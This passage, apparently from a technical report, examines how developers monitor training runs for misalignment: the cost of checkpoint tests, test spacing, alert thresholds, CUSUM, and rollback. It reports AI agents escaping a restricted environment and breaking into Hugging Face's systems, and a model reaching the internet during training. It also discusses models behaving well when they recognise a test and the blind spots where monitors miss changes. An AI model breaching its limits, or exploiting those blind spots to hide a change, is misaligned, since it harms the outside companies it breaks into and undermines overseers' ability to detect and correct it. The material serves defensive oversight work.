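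Redwood saw an early draft of OpenAI's analysis, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication. But OpenAI kept the scale of the reinforcement learning a commercial secret, so the reviewers couldn't calculate how much pressure even a slight bias in the graders would have put on the model. They found the analysis reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI, but not convincing for those who suspect the company of reporting selectively.

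## What dense monitoring costs

How many checkpoints a developer or outside assessor tests depends largely on cost. The costs include storing the checkpoints, running the model, fitting interpretability tools such as crosscoders, testing behaviour, and paying people to read the results. Most single measurements cost very little compared with a long pretraining run, but a thorough behavioural test can cost more than a short fine-tuning run.

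### Counting operations

Engineers estimate compute by counting arithmetic operations. To process one token, a model with *N* parameters uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or about 2*N* operations in total. Training must also calculate how to change each parameter, which takes about 4*N* more operations per token. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. Both estimates omit the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text, so they are too low for very long passages.

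If a developer runs *T* tokens through each of *K* checkpoints, the cost as a share of training is

$$\frac{2N \cdot T \cdot K}{6N \cdot D} = \frac{TK}{3D}$$

Model size cancels out, so the relative overhead of monitoring depends on how many tokens the developer uses for it compared with how many the model trains on.

### A worked example

For example, a developer might train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens over 30 days, saving 1,000 checkpoints, or one every 43 minutes. Training would take 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

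At two bytes per parameter, the weights of one checkpoint take up 140 gigabytes, and the whole series takes up 140 terabytes. For every weight, the optimizer state typically adds a more precise copy and two running averages, at four bytes each, which brings the series to about one petabyte (1,000 terabytes). Comparing checkpoints requires only the weights, so the developer could keep the optimizer state for only every twentieth checkpoint and store about 180 terabytes in all.

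The compute costs vary far more:

| Work done for all 1,000 checkpoints | Operations | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Running 115 prompts of 100 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00003% |
| Generating 10,000 answers of 500 tokens | 7 × 10²⁰ | 0.01% |
| Fitting a joint crosscoder to one layer | 4.1 × 10²² | 0.7% |
| Collecting activations on 400 million tokens | 5.6 × 10²² | 0.9% |
| Estimating the local learning coefficient | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.7% |

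The trait-space monitor projects 115 prompts onto its seven directions. The projection adds almost no time, and loading the weights would probably take longer than running the prompts. If storage delivers 10 gigabytes a second, each checkpoint takes 14 seconds to load.

Behavioural tests take more hardware time than their operation count suggests, because a model can read all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to write an answer one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. Even if this made the answers take ten times as long, they would use only about 0.1% as much hardware time as training, plus whatever grading requires. Tests in which the model acts through tools are longer. A set of 1,000 tasks with 100,000 tokens each would use about 0.2% as much compute as training, before allowing for this inefficiency.

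### Fitting crosscoders

The figure of 400 million tokens is roughly what Bayazit and colleagues used to train each of their crosscoders, which covered two or three checkpoints of models with about a billion parameters. They used a single A100 data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. They trained each crosscoder with three random seeds, and each extra seed requires another full training run. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) trained three crosscoders, each covering two models, in 18 hours on between half and all of the capacity of eight A100s, or 72 to 144 GPU-hours in total.

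A crosscoder for the whole series in the worked example would be far larger, because each checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder matrix. With about a million features (2²⁰) and activations 8,192 numbers wide, each matrix has 8.6 billion entries. The crosscoder would therefore have

$$2 \times 2^{20} \times 8{,}192 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13}$$

parameters for a single layer, or about 245 times as many as the model. With the optimizer state, training it would take about 240 terabytes of memory, enough to fill 3,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Fitting it on 400 million tokens would take only 0.7% of the compute used for training, so the developer would run out of memory long before compute became a problem.

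The activations are also hard to store. Those from one layer would take up 6.6 terabytes per checkpoint and 6.6 petabytes for the series, several times as much as the checkpoints. The developer could avoid saving them by running all 1,000 checkpoints at once and feeding their activations straight to the crosscoder, but the weights alone would then occupy 140 terabytes of GPU memory.

A crosscoder with a million features would probably need more text, which would make compute matter more. In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, some SAE features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training, even though the dictionary was much smaller. Using 10 billion tokens here would increase the compute for collecting activations to 22% of training compute, and the compute for fitting the crosscoder to 16%.

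The simplest remedy is to include fewer checkpoints. He and colleagues and Ge and colleagues both used 32, and with that many the same crosscoder would have 550 billion parameters and fit on about 100 GPUs. Fitting the dictionary to the readout, as He and colleagues did, removes the need to collect activations, though each checkpoint still needs its own encoder and decoder. SAE-Track needs only one SAE in memory at a time, which would take about 240 gigabytes with its optimizer state. If the token counts from Pythia-410M were enough for a much larger model, which nobody has shown, running the text through the model for all 1,000 SAEs would take about 0.03% of the training compute.

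### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Estimating the local learning coefficient takes more compute because the sampler has to calculate gradients. Each sampling step uses about as much compute per token as a training step, or three times as much as a forward pass.

Hoogland and colleagues used 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, or 4,000 steps in total. If every step uses a batch of 100,000 tokens, one estimate processes 400 million tokens and uses three times as much compute as collecting activations on the same amount of text. Estimates at all 1,000 checkpoints would use 2.7% of the training run's compute. With batches of 4 million tokens, a plausible size for training a model this large, they would use slightly more compute than the whole training run, because each estimate takes 4,000 steps and the model takes only 3,750 training steps between checkpoints.

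The developer would also need trial runs to choose the step size and other settings. Refined coefficients multiply the compute needed because each attention head requires its own sampling. If each head took as much compute as the whole model, estimating every head at every checkpoint in a model with 5,000 heads would take about 130 times the compute of training, even with the small batches. Measuring the coefficient occasionally for the whole model is practical, since 50 checkpoints with batches of 100,000 tokens would take about 0.13% of training compute.

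### Human review

These measurements produce far more than people can read. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of 20 transcripts per checkpoint, 1,000 checkpoints take 1,667 hours, or about a year of one person's work. Reviewing new features would take even longer, because if only 0.1% of a million features looked new at each checkpoint, the log would gain 1,000 entries every 43 minutes. Language models would have to do nearly all of the reading, which adds compute and another source of error. People would see only the cases the models flagged.

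### Why short fine-tuning runs are different

A fine-tuning run may train on less than a ten-millionth as much text as a pretraining run, but a reliable behavioural test needs just as many answers. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, went through them twice, and measured 13 checkpoints. If each example has 300 tokens, the model trains on only 600,000 tokens. Suppose that each prompt or question has 50 tokens and each answer 300. The formula from the start of this section then gives:

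| Measurement at all 13 checkpoints | Share of training compute |
|---|---|
| Running 115 prompts | 4% |
| Generating one answer to each of 72 questions | 18% |
| Generating 1,000 answers | 253% |

The shares are about 50% larger with LoRA, because training doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights. The shares also don't include using another model to grade the answers.

Nghiem and colleagues' 72-question test was small enough to use less compute than the training, but it measured the misalignment rate only roughly. A developer who wanted an accurate rate at every checkpoint would use more compute for testing than for training. Reading activations takes about a quarter as many operations as the 72-question test and a sixtieth as many as the 1,000-answer test. The difference in running time is probably larger, since the model can read all 115 prompts in one pass but needs 300 passes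 in a row to write a 300-token answer.

However, Nghiem and colleagues identify calibration as the main up-front burden of using the monitor. For each model, they trained 12 calibration runs and tested behaviour at 156 checkpoints. On the new datasets, testing only flagged checkpoints would have saved about seven behavioural tests per run, so the monitor would have to cover about 23 runs to save as many tests as calibration used. A developer whose runs are nearly all safe would save almost 13 tests per run and break even after about 12 runs. Neither figure includes the compute for training the calibration runs, and a change of model or training method may require calibrating again.

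The monitor therefore suits a company that fine-tunes the same model many times, such as one that offers fine-tuning to its customers. Someone fine-tuning a model once would do better to test its behaviour directly at a few checkpoints.

### How far apart to space tests

Testing too often wastes compute, but if tests are too far apart, the run continues after something has gone wrong and that training is wasted. A simple model shows how to balance these two kinds of waste.

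Suppose that a test costs *c* hours of training, either because the run pauses or because the test uses hardware that could have been training. Testing every *d* hours then costs *c*/*d* per hour of training. Suppose also that unwanted changes begin at an average rate of *r* per hour and that the next test always detects them. A change is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so training continues for *d*/2 hours on average before anyone finds out. If the developer discards that training, the expected loss is *rd*/2 per hour. The total cost per hour is

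$$C(d) = \frac{c}{d} + \frac{rd}{2}$$

This is lowest where its slope, −*c*/*d*² + *r*/2, is zero:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{r}}$$

If a test takes half an hour and an unwanted change begins every 720 hours on average, the best spacing between tests is √720, or about 27 hours. In the worked example, the developer would test about 27 of the 1,000 saved checkpoints. The tests and the discarded training would each take up about 1.9% of the run, or 3.7% together.

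Computer engineers have used nearly the same formula since 1974 to decide how often to save work in case of hardware failure. Young's rule sets the interval between saves to the square root of twice the product of the time a save takes and the average time between failures. On average, a failure destroys half an interval of work done since the last save, and an unwanted change spoils half an interval of work done before the next test.

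Engineers can estimate the failure rate of their hardware from past failures, but nobody knows how often dangerous changes begin in a large training run. A moderate error in estimating this rate adds little to the total cost. If the true rate is four times as high as the developer assumed, the tests will be twice as far apart as they should be, which raises the total cost by 25%. A hundredfold error makes the total cost about five times as high as it needs to be.

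The formula also assumes that the developer can return to a checkpoint from just before the change. This is realistic in the worked example, because about 37 checkpoints are saved between consecutive tests. The developer can test the middle one, see which half contains the change, and repeat, which takes at most six more tests. If the developer had saved only the tested checkpoints, they would lose the entire interval instead of half, and the best spacing would fall to √(*c*/*r*), or about 19 hours.

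Tests also miss some problems. If tests are spaced *d* apart and each detects an existing problem with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average delay before detection is *d*(1/*p* − 1/2). At *p* = 0.5, the best spacing is 15 to 16 hours. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the results are not independent, and repeating the same test more often would achieve little.

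False alarms increase the best spacing between tests. If 2% of tests wrongly stop the run for 24 hours, the average time lost per test rises by almost half an hour, and the best spacing rises to about 38 hours.

The least realistic assumption is that late detection does no harm beyond wasting compute. If each hour of delay did 100 times as much damage as losing an hour of training, the best interval between checks would be 2.7 hours. Even that may be far too long for a model that can act on the internet while it trains.

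### Screening before testing

A developer can test more often without spending more by using a cheap screen to decide which checkpoints need the full test. If the screen costs *s* hours and flags a share *q* of the safe checkpoints, the average cost of checking a safe checkpoint falls from *c* to *s* + *qc*. Substituting this for *c* in the spacing rule gives

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2(s + qc)}{r}}$$

Suppose the screen takes 0.01 hours (36 seconds) and flags 2% of safe checkpoints, about the false positive rate that Nghiem and colleagues report. The average time per check falls from 0.5 to 0.02 hours. The developer can then check every 5.4 hours instead of every 27, and the total overhead falls from 3.7% of the run to 0.75%.

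This assumes that the screen misses nothing, but the trait-space monitor does miss some problems. Developers therefore need to run the full test on some checkpoints that pass the screen. Testing a random 5% of those would raise the best spacing to 8 hours and the total overhead to 1.1%. But a problem that the screen never flagged would go undetected for an average of 20 checks, or about 160 hours. Also running the full test on a fixed schedule, perhaps every few days, would cap the delay.

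AI companies already use the same arrangement to detect misuse. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both describe systems in which probes read a model's activations and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Google's probes read one middle layer and cover only the user's input, whereas Anthropic's read all layers and also cover the model's replies. Both systems look for dangerous requests, such as those for help with weapons or cyberattacks, so their success doesn't show that probes would catch a change in the model itself.

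Testing more often near expected transitions also saves compute. Under the spacing rule, tests should be twice as close together when onsets are four times as frequent. Stecher and colleagues found that features changed about 40 times faster per step in roughly the first 1% of training than afterwards. If unwanted behaviours followed the same pattern, which nobody has established, tests in that early period should be about six times as close together. This would add only one or two tests to a 720-hour run, because the period lasts about seven hours.

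Few transitions are this predictable, and a developer can't go back and save a checkpoint that later turns out to be useful. Saving checkpoints often and testing only some of them is safer, since 140 terabytes of storage is a small expense for a run of this size. When two successive tests give different results, the developer can test the checkpoints between them. This works for lasting changes but misses a behaviour that appears and disappears between two tests. Running the screen on every saved checkpoint might catch it.

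### OpenAI's live monitoring

The best-known figure for the compute overhead of monitoring training is actually an estimate for a different activity, monitoring models that use tools. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had expanded this kind of monitoring after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and adds that it varies widely between workloads.

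Inference compute is the compute OpenAI uses to run a model, including to produce rollouts during reinforcement learning, but not to update its weights. If a run used 70% of its compute on rollouts and OpenAI monitored all of them at a 20% overhead, monitoring would add 14% to the run's compute. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company didn't disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so nobody outside the company can calculate the overall overhead.

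The system's activation classifiers check every token the model produces and pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If the activity probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they must pause the activity. The activity could therefore continue for an hour after detection even if everyone meets these targets.

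OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the later design. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a language model reviews whatever the probes flag and a random 5% of what they don't flag. Reinforcement learning runs on the most advanced models go straight to the language model because of how sensitive the probes are. This makes sense if the probes would flag most of the activity in those runs, since screening would save little if the language model had to review nearly everything anyway.

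OpenAI has also reported that, in a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, its monitoring system could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. That was more than 30 hours before the real agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what it had to catch, so a real case from September is better evidence. Within 15 minutes, the system flagged a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Both accounts come from OpenAI. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI can block all further output from a job within 35 seconds of being told to stop it.

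All of this monitoring tracks activity as it happens rather than comparing checkpoints. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists fixed tests separately from monitoring during training. Live monitoring has to read everything the model produces, so the compute it needs rises with the number of rollouts, while a checkpoint test needs the same compute however much the model did between saves. The 20% figure therefore doesn't indicate how much compute checkpoint comparison needs. In the worked example, testing 10,000 answers at each of 1,000 checkpoints took about 0.01% of training compute. The developer in that example saves a checkpoint only every 43 minutes, so checkpoint comparison could not meet the 30-minute target.

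## Setting an alert threshold

Readings, however frequent, lead to action only if someone has decided which ones require it. An alert threshold is the value of a monitored signal above which the developer must respond in a stated way. To apply it, staff need to know exactly which signal it refers to, what baseline to compare it with, how many consecutive readings must cross it, and what to do when they have.

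*K2-V2* (2025), a report on training an open language model, describes alert thresholds for sudden rises in the training loss. At every step, the monitoring system examines a window of recent steps. To trigger an alert, the loss must stay above a floor and also reach a higher peak, so a loss that is high but stable doesn't count. The system uses one set of limits to notify staff and a stricter set, covering a wider window, to restart the run automatically.

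Choosing a limit for misalignment is harder. Nghiem and colleagues set the limit for their trait-space monitor using only calibration data. They tried limits between 1% and 20%, each time fitting the monitor on two random seeds and testing it on the third. Their scoring rule penalised false alarms more heavily than misses. They chose 6% because it scored almost as well as 5% (93.4% against 93.6%) with about half the miss rate (8.4% against 16.0%). The two miss rates aren't strictly comparable, because changing the limit also changed which checkpoints counted as dangerous.

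### Known dangers and unfamiliar changes

Some alerts are for a danger that developers have seen before, such as emergent misalignment. Developers have labelled examples of it, so they can estimate how often the monitor misses it or raises a false alarm. If both rates are low, an alert can justify a strong response. Other alerts flag any reading that differs from those of healthy runs. Developers have no examples of the failure in this case, so they can estimate only the false alarm rate. Such an alert is a reason to investigate, but is rarely enough on its own to stop a run.

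Monitoring can miss a decline if you don't know what to look for. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) studied small networks that turn images into lists of numbers. Kakati generated the images from three known factors. In nine of ten runs at the default settings, the factors suddenly became harder to read from the network's output, although the training loss kept falling. Kakati also tracked 11 signals that can be measured without knowing the factors. Most kept improving, and eight scored better in the damaged runs than in the undamaged ones.

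Kakati had also mistakenly computed one signal in a non-standard way, from groups of images that shared one factor and differed in the other two. This version gave timely alarms in 23 to 25 of 26 declines, and at most one false alarm among 13 runs that didn't decline. The standard version gave a timely alarm in at most one decline. But computing the non-standard version requires knowing the factors, which developers don't know in a real training run.

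An alert for unfamiliar changes should also respond to both rises and falls in a metric. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes experiments that deliberately damaged the training of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and tracked effective rank, a measure of how evenly activations spread across their dimensions. A conventional monitor that watched for change in only one direction completely missed the fault when it was duplicated training data.

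### When danger is rare

The trait-space monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. The chance that a flagged checkpoint is dangerous also depends on how common dangerous checkpoints are:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here *s* is the share of dangerous checkpoints that the monitor flags, *f* is the share of safe ones that it flags, and *π* is the share of all checkpoints that are dangerous.

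In the main test, 217 of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous. The monitor flagged 213 of those and five safe ones, so about 98% of its flags were right. If only one checkpoint in 1,000 were dangerous and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, then among 100,000 checkpoints it would flag about 98 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 2,000 safe ones. Only about 5% of its flags would be right.

The 5% estimate for the share of flags that are correct is uncertain, because Nghiem and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.4% to 4.4% for the false positive rate. Across that range, the share would fall from about 20% to 2%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a developer would need about 3,000 independent safe checkpoints with no false alarms.

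A flag that is right 5% of the time is still useful if the next step is a behavioural test, because a flagged checkpoint is about 47 times as likely to be dangerous as it seemed before the flag. But such a flag is a poor reason to halt an expensive run automatically. The developer should expect about 10 false alarms in a run with 500 safe checkpoints, and staff who have dismissed that many may check later alerts less carefully.

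### Requiring two flags in a row

Responding only when the monitor flags two checkpoints in a row would reduce false alarms. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags two successive safe checkpoints is 0.02², or 0.04%. The expected number of false alarms over 500 safe checkpoints falls from 10 to 0.2. If one pair in 1,000 is dangerous, about 71% of alerts are correct. However, the alert comes one checkpoint later, and the chance of missing a dangerous pair rises from 1.8% to 3.6%.

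Successive checkpoints aren't independent, though. The weights change little in ten training steps, and the monitor uses the same prompts and the same fitted forest each time, so whatever causes an error at one checkpoint will probably cause it again at the next. In the main test, two of the five false flags came from successive checkpoints of a single Qwen run. If errors had been independent, the chance of at least one such pair in the whole test would have been about 8%. This is a single case, but it is consistent with errors tending to repeat.

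If a false flag has a 50% chance of recurring at the next checkpoint, the false alarm rate for pairs is 1% instead of 0.04%, and the developer should expect five false pairs over 500 checkpoints instead of 0.2. A behavioural test with new questions would confirm a flag better than running the same monitor again ten steps later.

Correlation between successive readings also weakens formal guarantees about false alarms. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) monitors a model as it generates text, using a test that in theory limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. According to the paper, this guarantee may not hold in practice because the readings are correlated.

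### Testing thousands of features

Monitoring many signals at once causes a similar problem. The largest crosscoder that Ge and colleagues fitted to Pythia-160M has 98,304 features. Testing each one for change at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 98 false alarms at every checkpoint, in addition to any spurious births caused by the dictionary's random seed.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at a checkpoint below 5%, an alert on any feature would require a *p*-value below 0.05/98,304, or about one in two million. (The *p*-value is the probability of measuring a change at least as large as the one observed if nothing has really changed.) Many real changes would not meet this threshold.

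False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of flags that are wrong. The usual method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, works as follows:

1. Sort the *p*-values of all *m* features from smallest to largest.
2. Choose the share of false flags to tolerate, *q*.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*th *p*-value is at most *kq*/*m*.
4. Flag the first *k* features.

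Suppose 200 features have changed so much that their *p*-values are close to zero, and *q* is 10%. The method will flag about 222 features, of which about 22 are false. The simple cut-off of one in 1,000 would flag about 298, including 98 false ones. The advantage shrinks when few features change. If only one has changed, it needs a *p*-value of about one in a million to be flagged, which is almost as strict as Bonferroni.

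The method also doesn't account for repeated testing over time. Even when nothing has changed, it flags something at up to 10% of checkpoints, or as many as 100 in a series of 1,000. The standard version assumes that the features are independent or positively related in a particular way. A version without this assumption is about 12 times stricter for a dictionary of this size.

Developers can also reduce the number of tests by grouping features in advance. With 500 groups of about 200 features each, a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 gives one false alarm every two checkpoints on average. Gerasimov and colleagues found that different seeds divide the same subspaces into different features, so the total activity in a subspace may also be more reproducible than the activity of any feature within it.

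However, averaging can hide a change in one feature. If the 200 features in a group vary independently and one of them rises by 10 standard deviations, the group average rises by only 0.7 of its own standard deviation. Features already linked to a known danger are better kept on a short separate list and tested individually.

### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

A threshold on single readings ignores most of the series. Ten slightly high readings in a row can be stronger evidence of a change than one very high reading. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up such small excesses:

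$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The sum *S* starts at zero. At each checkpoint *t*, *z* is the reading's distance from its healthy average in standard deviations, and *k*, called the slack, is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alert comes when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. *S* can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay a later alert. To detect falls as well, the developer keeps a second sum with the sign of *z* reversed.

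Suppose that a monitor's estimated misalignment rate averages 2% on healthy runs, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The slack is 0.5 and the threshold is 4. In this invented series, the model begins to change at checkpoint 5:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 2.3% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
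| Distance from average, *z* | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Cumulative sum, *S* | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

The alert comes at checkpoint 8, although no reading is close to 6%. The standard way to date the change is to find where the sum was last at zero, which *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) also describes. Here that is checkpoint 2, which is two checkpoints too early.

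The slack should be half the rise that the developer most wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a rise of one standard deviation. This follows from the general form of CUSUM, which *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses. Each reading adds the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after the change and its probability before. For normally distributed readings whose mean rises by *δ* standard deviations, this equals *δ*(*z* − *δ*/2), where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds the old mean and *δ*/2 is the slack.

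Raising *h* reduces false alarms but delays detection. For independent, normally distributed readings and a slack of 0.5, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold *h* | Healthy checkpoints before a false alarm | Checkpoints to detect a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 |

By comparison, an alert on any single reading more than three standard deviations above average would give a false alarm about every 740 checkpoints and take 44 checkpoints to detect the same rise. This rule detects a very large jump faster, so a developer could reasonably use both.

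### Sequential tests on training runs

Most recent work that applies CUSUM to language models monitors the text they produce, but a few 2026 studies apply it or similar tests to training. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses CUSUM on a completed series of checkpoints to find when a model begins to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the task partway through training and tests whether a detector picks up the change. More sensitive settings detected the change earlier but raised many more alarms before it happened, while a longer window reduced these alarms but delayed detection.

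Kakati ran CUSUM and two similar tests on the image networks. Training signals drift even in healthy runs, so in one version Kakati subtracted the typical change at the same point in four control runs. The best combinations of an ordinary signal and a test raised a timely alarm in only 9 of 26 declines, and a false alarm in two to seven of the 13 runs that didn't decline. Kakati picked these combinations after seeing the results, so a developer choosing beforehand would probably have done worse.

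The faults in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* were easier to detect. The researchers trained three seeds and split each run into a healthy branch and faulty branches, which had duplicated data, too high a learning rate or a change of subject matter. They set thresholds using two seeds and tested them on the third. The alarm went off within 10 to 60 steps of every fault. It also went off on the healthy branch in all three tests, even though the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations.

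The healthy runs differed from each other by more than each one fluctuated. One had an effective rank of 814.2 and the others 812.9 and 813.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within a run. A constant difference of 1.1 is 2.2 standard deviations, which would look harmless in a single reading. But a CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 grows by 1.7 at each reading and passes a threshold of 12 at the eighth. When the researchers instead measured each branch from the point where it split off, one false alarm disappeared and the other two came after 140 and 240 steps.

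A developer can avoid this error by calibrating the threshold on whole runs instead of single readings. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of long conversations, uses the most sensitive threshold that triggers a false alarm at any point in no more than a chosen share of unchanged conversations. The same rule would automatically account for correlated readings and the number of tests if applied to training runs.

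Setting a threshold from past healthy runs requires many of them. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest value that any of *n* similar healthy runs reached, the next healthy run will exceed it with probability 1/(*n* + 1). That is 33% for two runs and 17% for five, and it takes 99 runs to reach 1%. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of robots, found that five calibration runs were too few to set a threshold with a 10% false alarm rate. Companies that fine-tune models can collect 99 healthy runs, but no developer has 99 comparable pretraining runs of its largest model.

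### What silence is worth

The absence of alerts is only as reassuring as the monitor is sensitive, where sensitivity is the share of real problems it detects. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a run has a problem, and that false alarms are rare. After a run without alerts, that chance falls to about 0.2% if the sensitivity is 98% and to about 5% if it is 50%, but it barely changes if the sensitivity is close to zero. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, the developer can't tell how far the chance has fallen.

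A monitor that catches past failures may miss new ones. In several tests with a new training method, model or kind of harmful data, the trait-space monitor missed between about 22% and 100% of dangerous checkpoints. In Qwen 2.5 14B, it missed all of them at a threshold of 6%. A threshold of 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 38% without any false alarms, but finding that value required the behavioural results.

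Defining harm differently can also change the miss rate. Nghiem and colleagues retested the checkpoints from their main experiment with 140 other prompts covering the seven traits, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its score fell markedly. Under this definition, the monitor missed 4.4% of dangerous checkpoints overall, but 21% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

One way to measure a monitor's sensitivity is to plant a known change in a test run and see whether the monitor detects it. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) amplified the gradients for several steps while training an image classifier, with 20 random seeds. Measurements on a separate set of examples revealed the fault earlier than triggers based on the training loss, without false alarms during normal training. The fault was deliberately severe, so the result is weak evidence that these measurements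 would detect gradual changes.

To test a misalignment monitor, a developer could copy a checkpoint, train the copy on data with a small share of harmful advice, and record whether the monitor raises an alert and how late. Repeating this with smaller shares would show the weakest change the monitor can detect. The developer would also need control runs without the harmful advice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes both kinds of check for a behavioural test. Two samples from the same model showed no difference, as expected, and fine-tuning on harmful advice produced a much larger shift than fine-tuning on correct advice.

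Even if a monitor detects all 20 planted changes, its true miss rate for changes of that kind could be as high as 14%. The larger problem is that the result may apply only to that kind of change. Kakati added noise to the outputs of 21 undamaged networks and applied CUSUM to the signal that had worked so well. Noise that obscured one factor triggered a timely alarm in 12 to 14 of the networks, but noise that obscured the other two factors triggered none. A developer who had planted only one of these kinds of noise would have thought the monitor either fairly sensitive or useless, depending on which kind they chose.

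### Fixed rules and judgement

The main argument for fixing thresholds in advance is that staff are under pressure to explain away an alert during a costly run. If they can raise the threshold after seeing the reading, the published error rates no longer apply. An outsider can also check whether the developer followed a rule written beforehand. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* registered its procedure before the test, so false alarms on healthy runs counted against the procedure. Choosing higher thresholds afterwards could easily have hidden them.

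The argument for using judgement is that a fixed threshold can be wrong for a particular run. Even rewording the trait-space monitor's instructions made its threshold less reliable. A developer who acted only on the threshold might also respond to a false alarm caused by a planned change in the training data, or ignore a deeply worrying transcript that a reviewer found when no signal had crossed its limit.

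If the threshold adjusts itself during the run, dangerous behaviour can become part of the baseline and stop triggering alerts. In one set of simulated robot tasks in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, a monitor that updated its threshold only after successful attempts flagged 94% of failing attempts by their end. When it updated after every attempt, it flagged 29%. A developer who recalibrates on recent checkpoints therefore needs independent evidence that those checkpoints were safe.

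Fixed rules make most sense for known dangers, because developers can measure both error rates. They can't do this for unfamiliar changes, so those require judgement. Even for known dangers, the rule can let staff use their judgement to pause a run without an alert, but require a further test before they ignore one. If staff override an alert, they should record the reason before they see how the run turns out. The developer's policy on stopping should set out what happens after a confirmed alert.

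## Halting, rolling back and branching a run

A developer who has confirmed an alert can respond in several ways, listed here from the mildest to the most severe:

| Response | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Test more | Runs further tests on the flagged checkpoint and its neighbours while training continues |
| Pause | Stops updating the weights, keeps everything needed to resume, and investigates |
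| Stop early | Ends the run and keeps the last checkpoint that passed the tests |
| Roll back | Returns to an earlier checkpoint and trains on from there |
| Branch | Continues from a saved checkpoint with different data, rewards or settings, sometimes in several versions at once |
| Abandon | Discards the run |

The order is rough, since pausing a large pretraining run for a week wastes far more compute than abandoning a short fine-tuning run. The choice also depends on what the developer knows about the fault. If they don't know when it began, they have to test earlier checkpoints before rolling back. They also need to know its cause to decide what to change in a branch.

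A rollback restores only the model itself, so if the faulty version has written training data or graded answers for other models, its effects on them remain. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace such uses so that they can remove the effects.

### What a rollback needs

To continue exactly as the original run would have done, the developer needs more than the saved weights:

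- the optimizer state
- the step number and the position in the learning-rate schedule
- the order of the training data and the point the run had reached in it
- the state of the random number generators
- the same code and settings, and ideally the same arrangement of hardware, because rounding errors depend on the order in which processors add numbers

To resume a reinforcement learning run from a checkpoint, the developer also has to restore the versions of the environments and graders in use when the checkpoint was saved, along with any rollouts that were unfinished then.

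These requirements limit how much storage the developer can save. In the earlier worked example, the developer kept the optimizer state for only every twentieth checkpoint. They could compare all 1,000 checkpoints but resume exactly from only 50 of them, one every 14.4 hours.

An exact rollback has an awkward consequence. Training can be written as a rule that turns one state into the next:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t,\, b_t,\, r_t)$$

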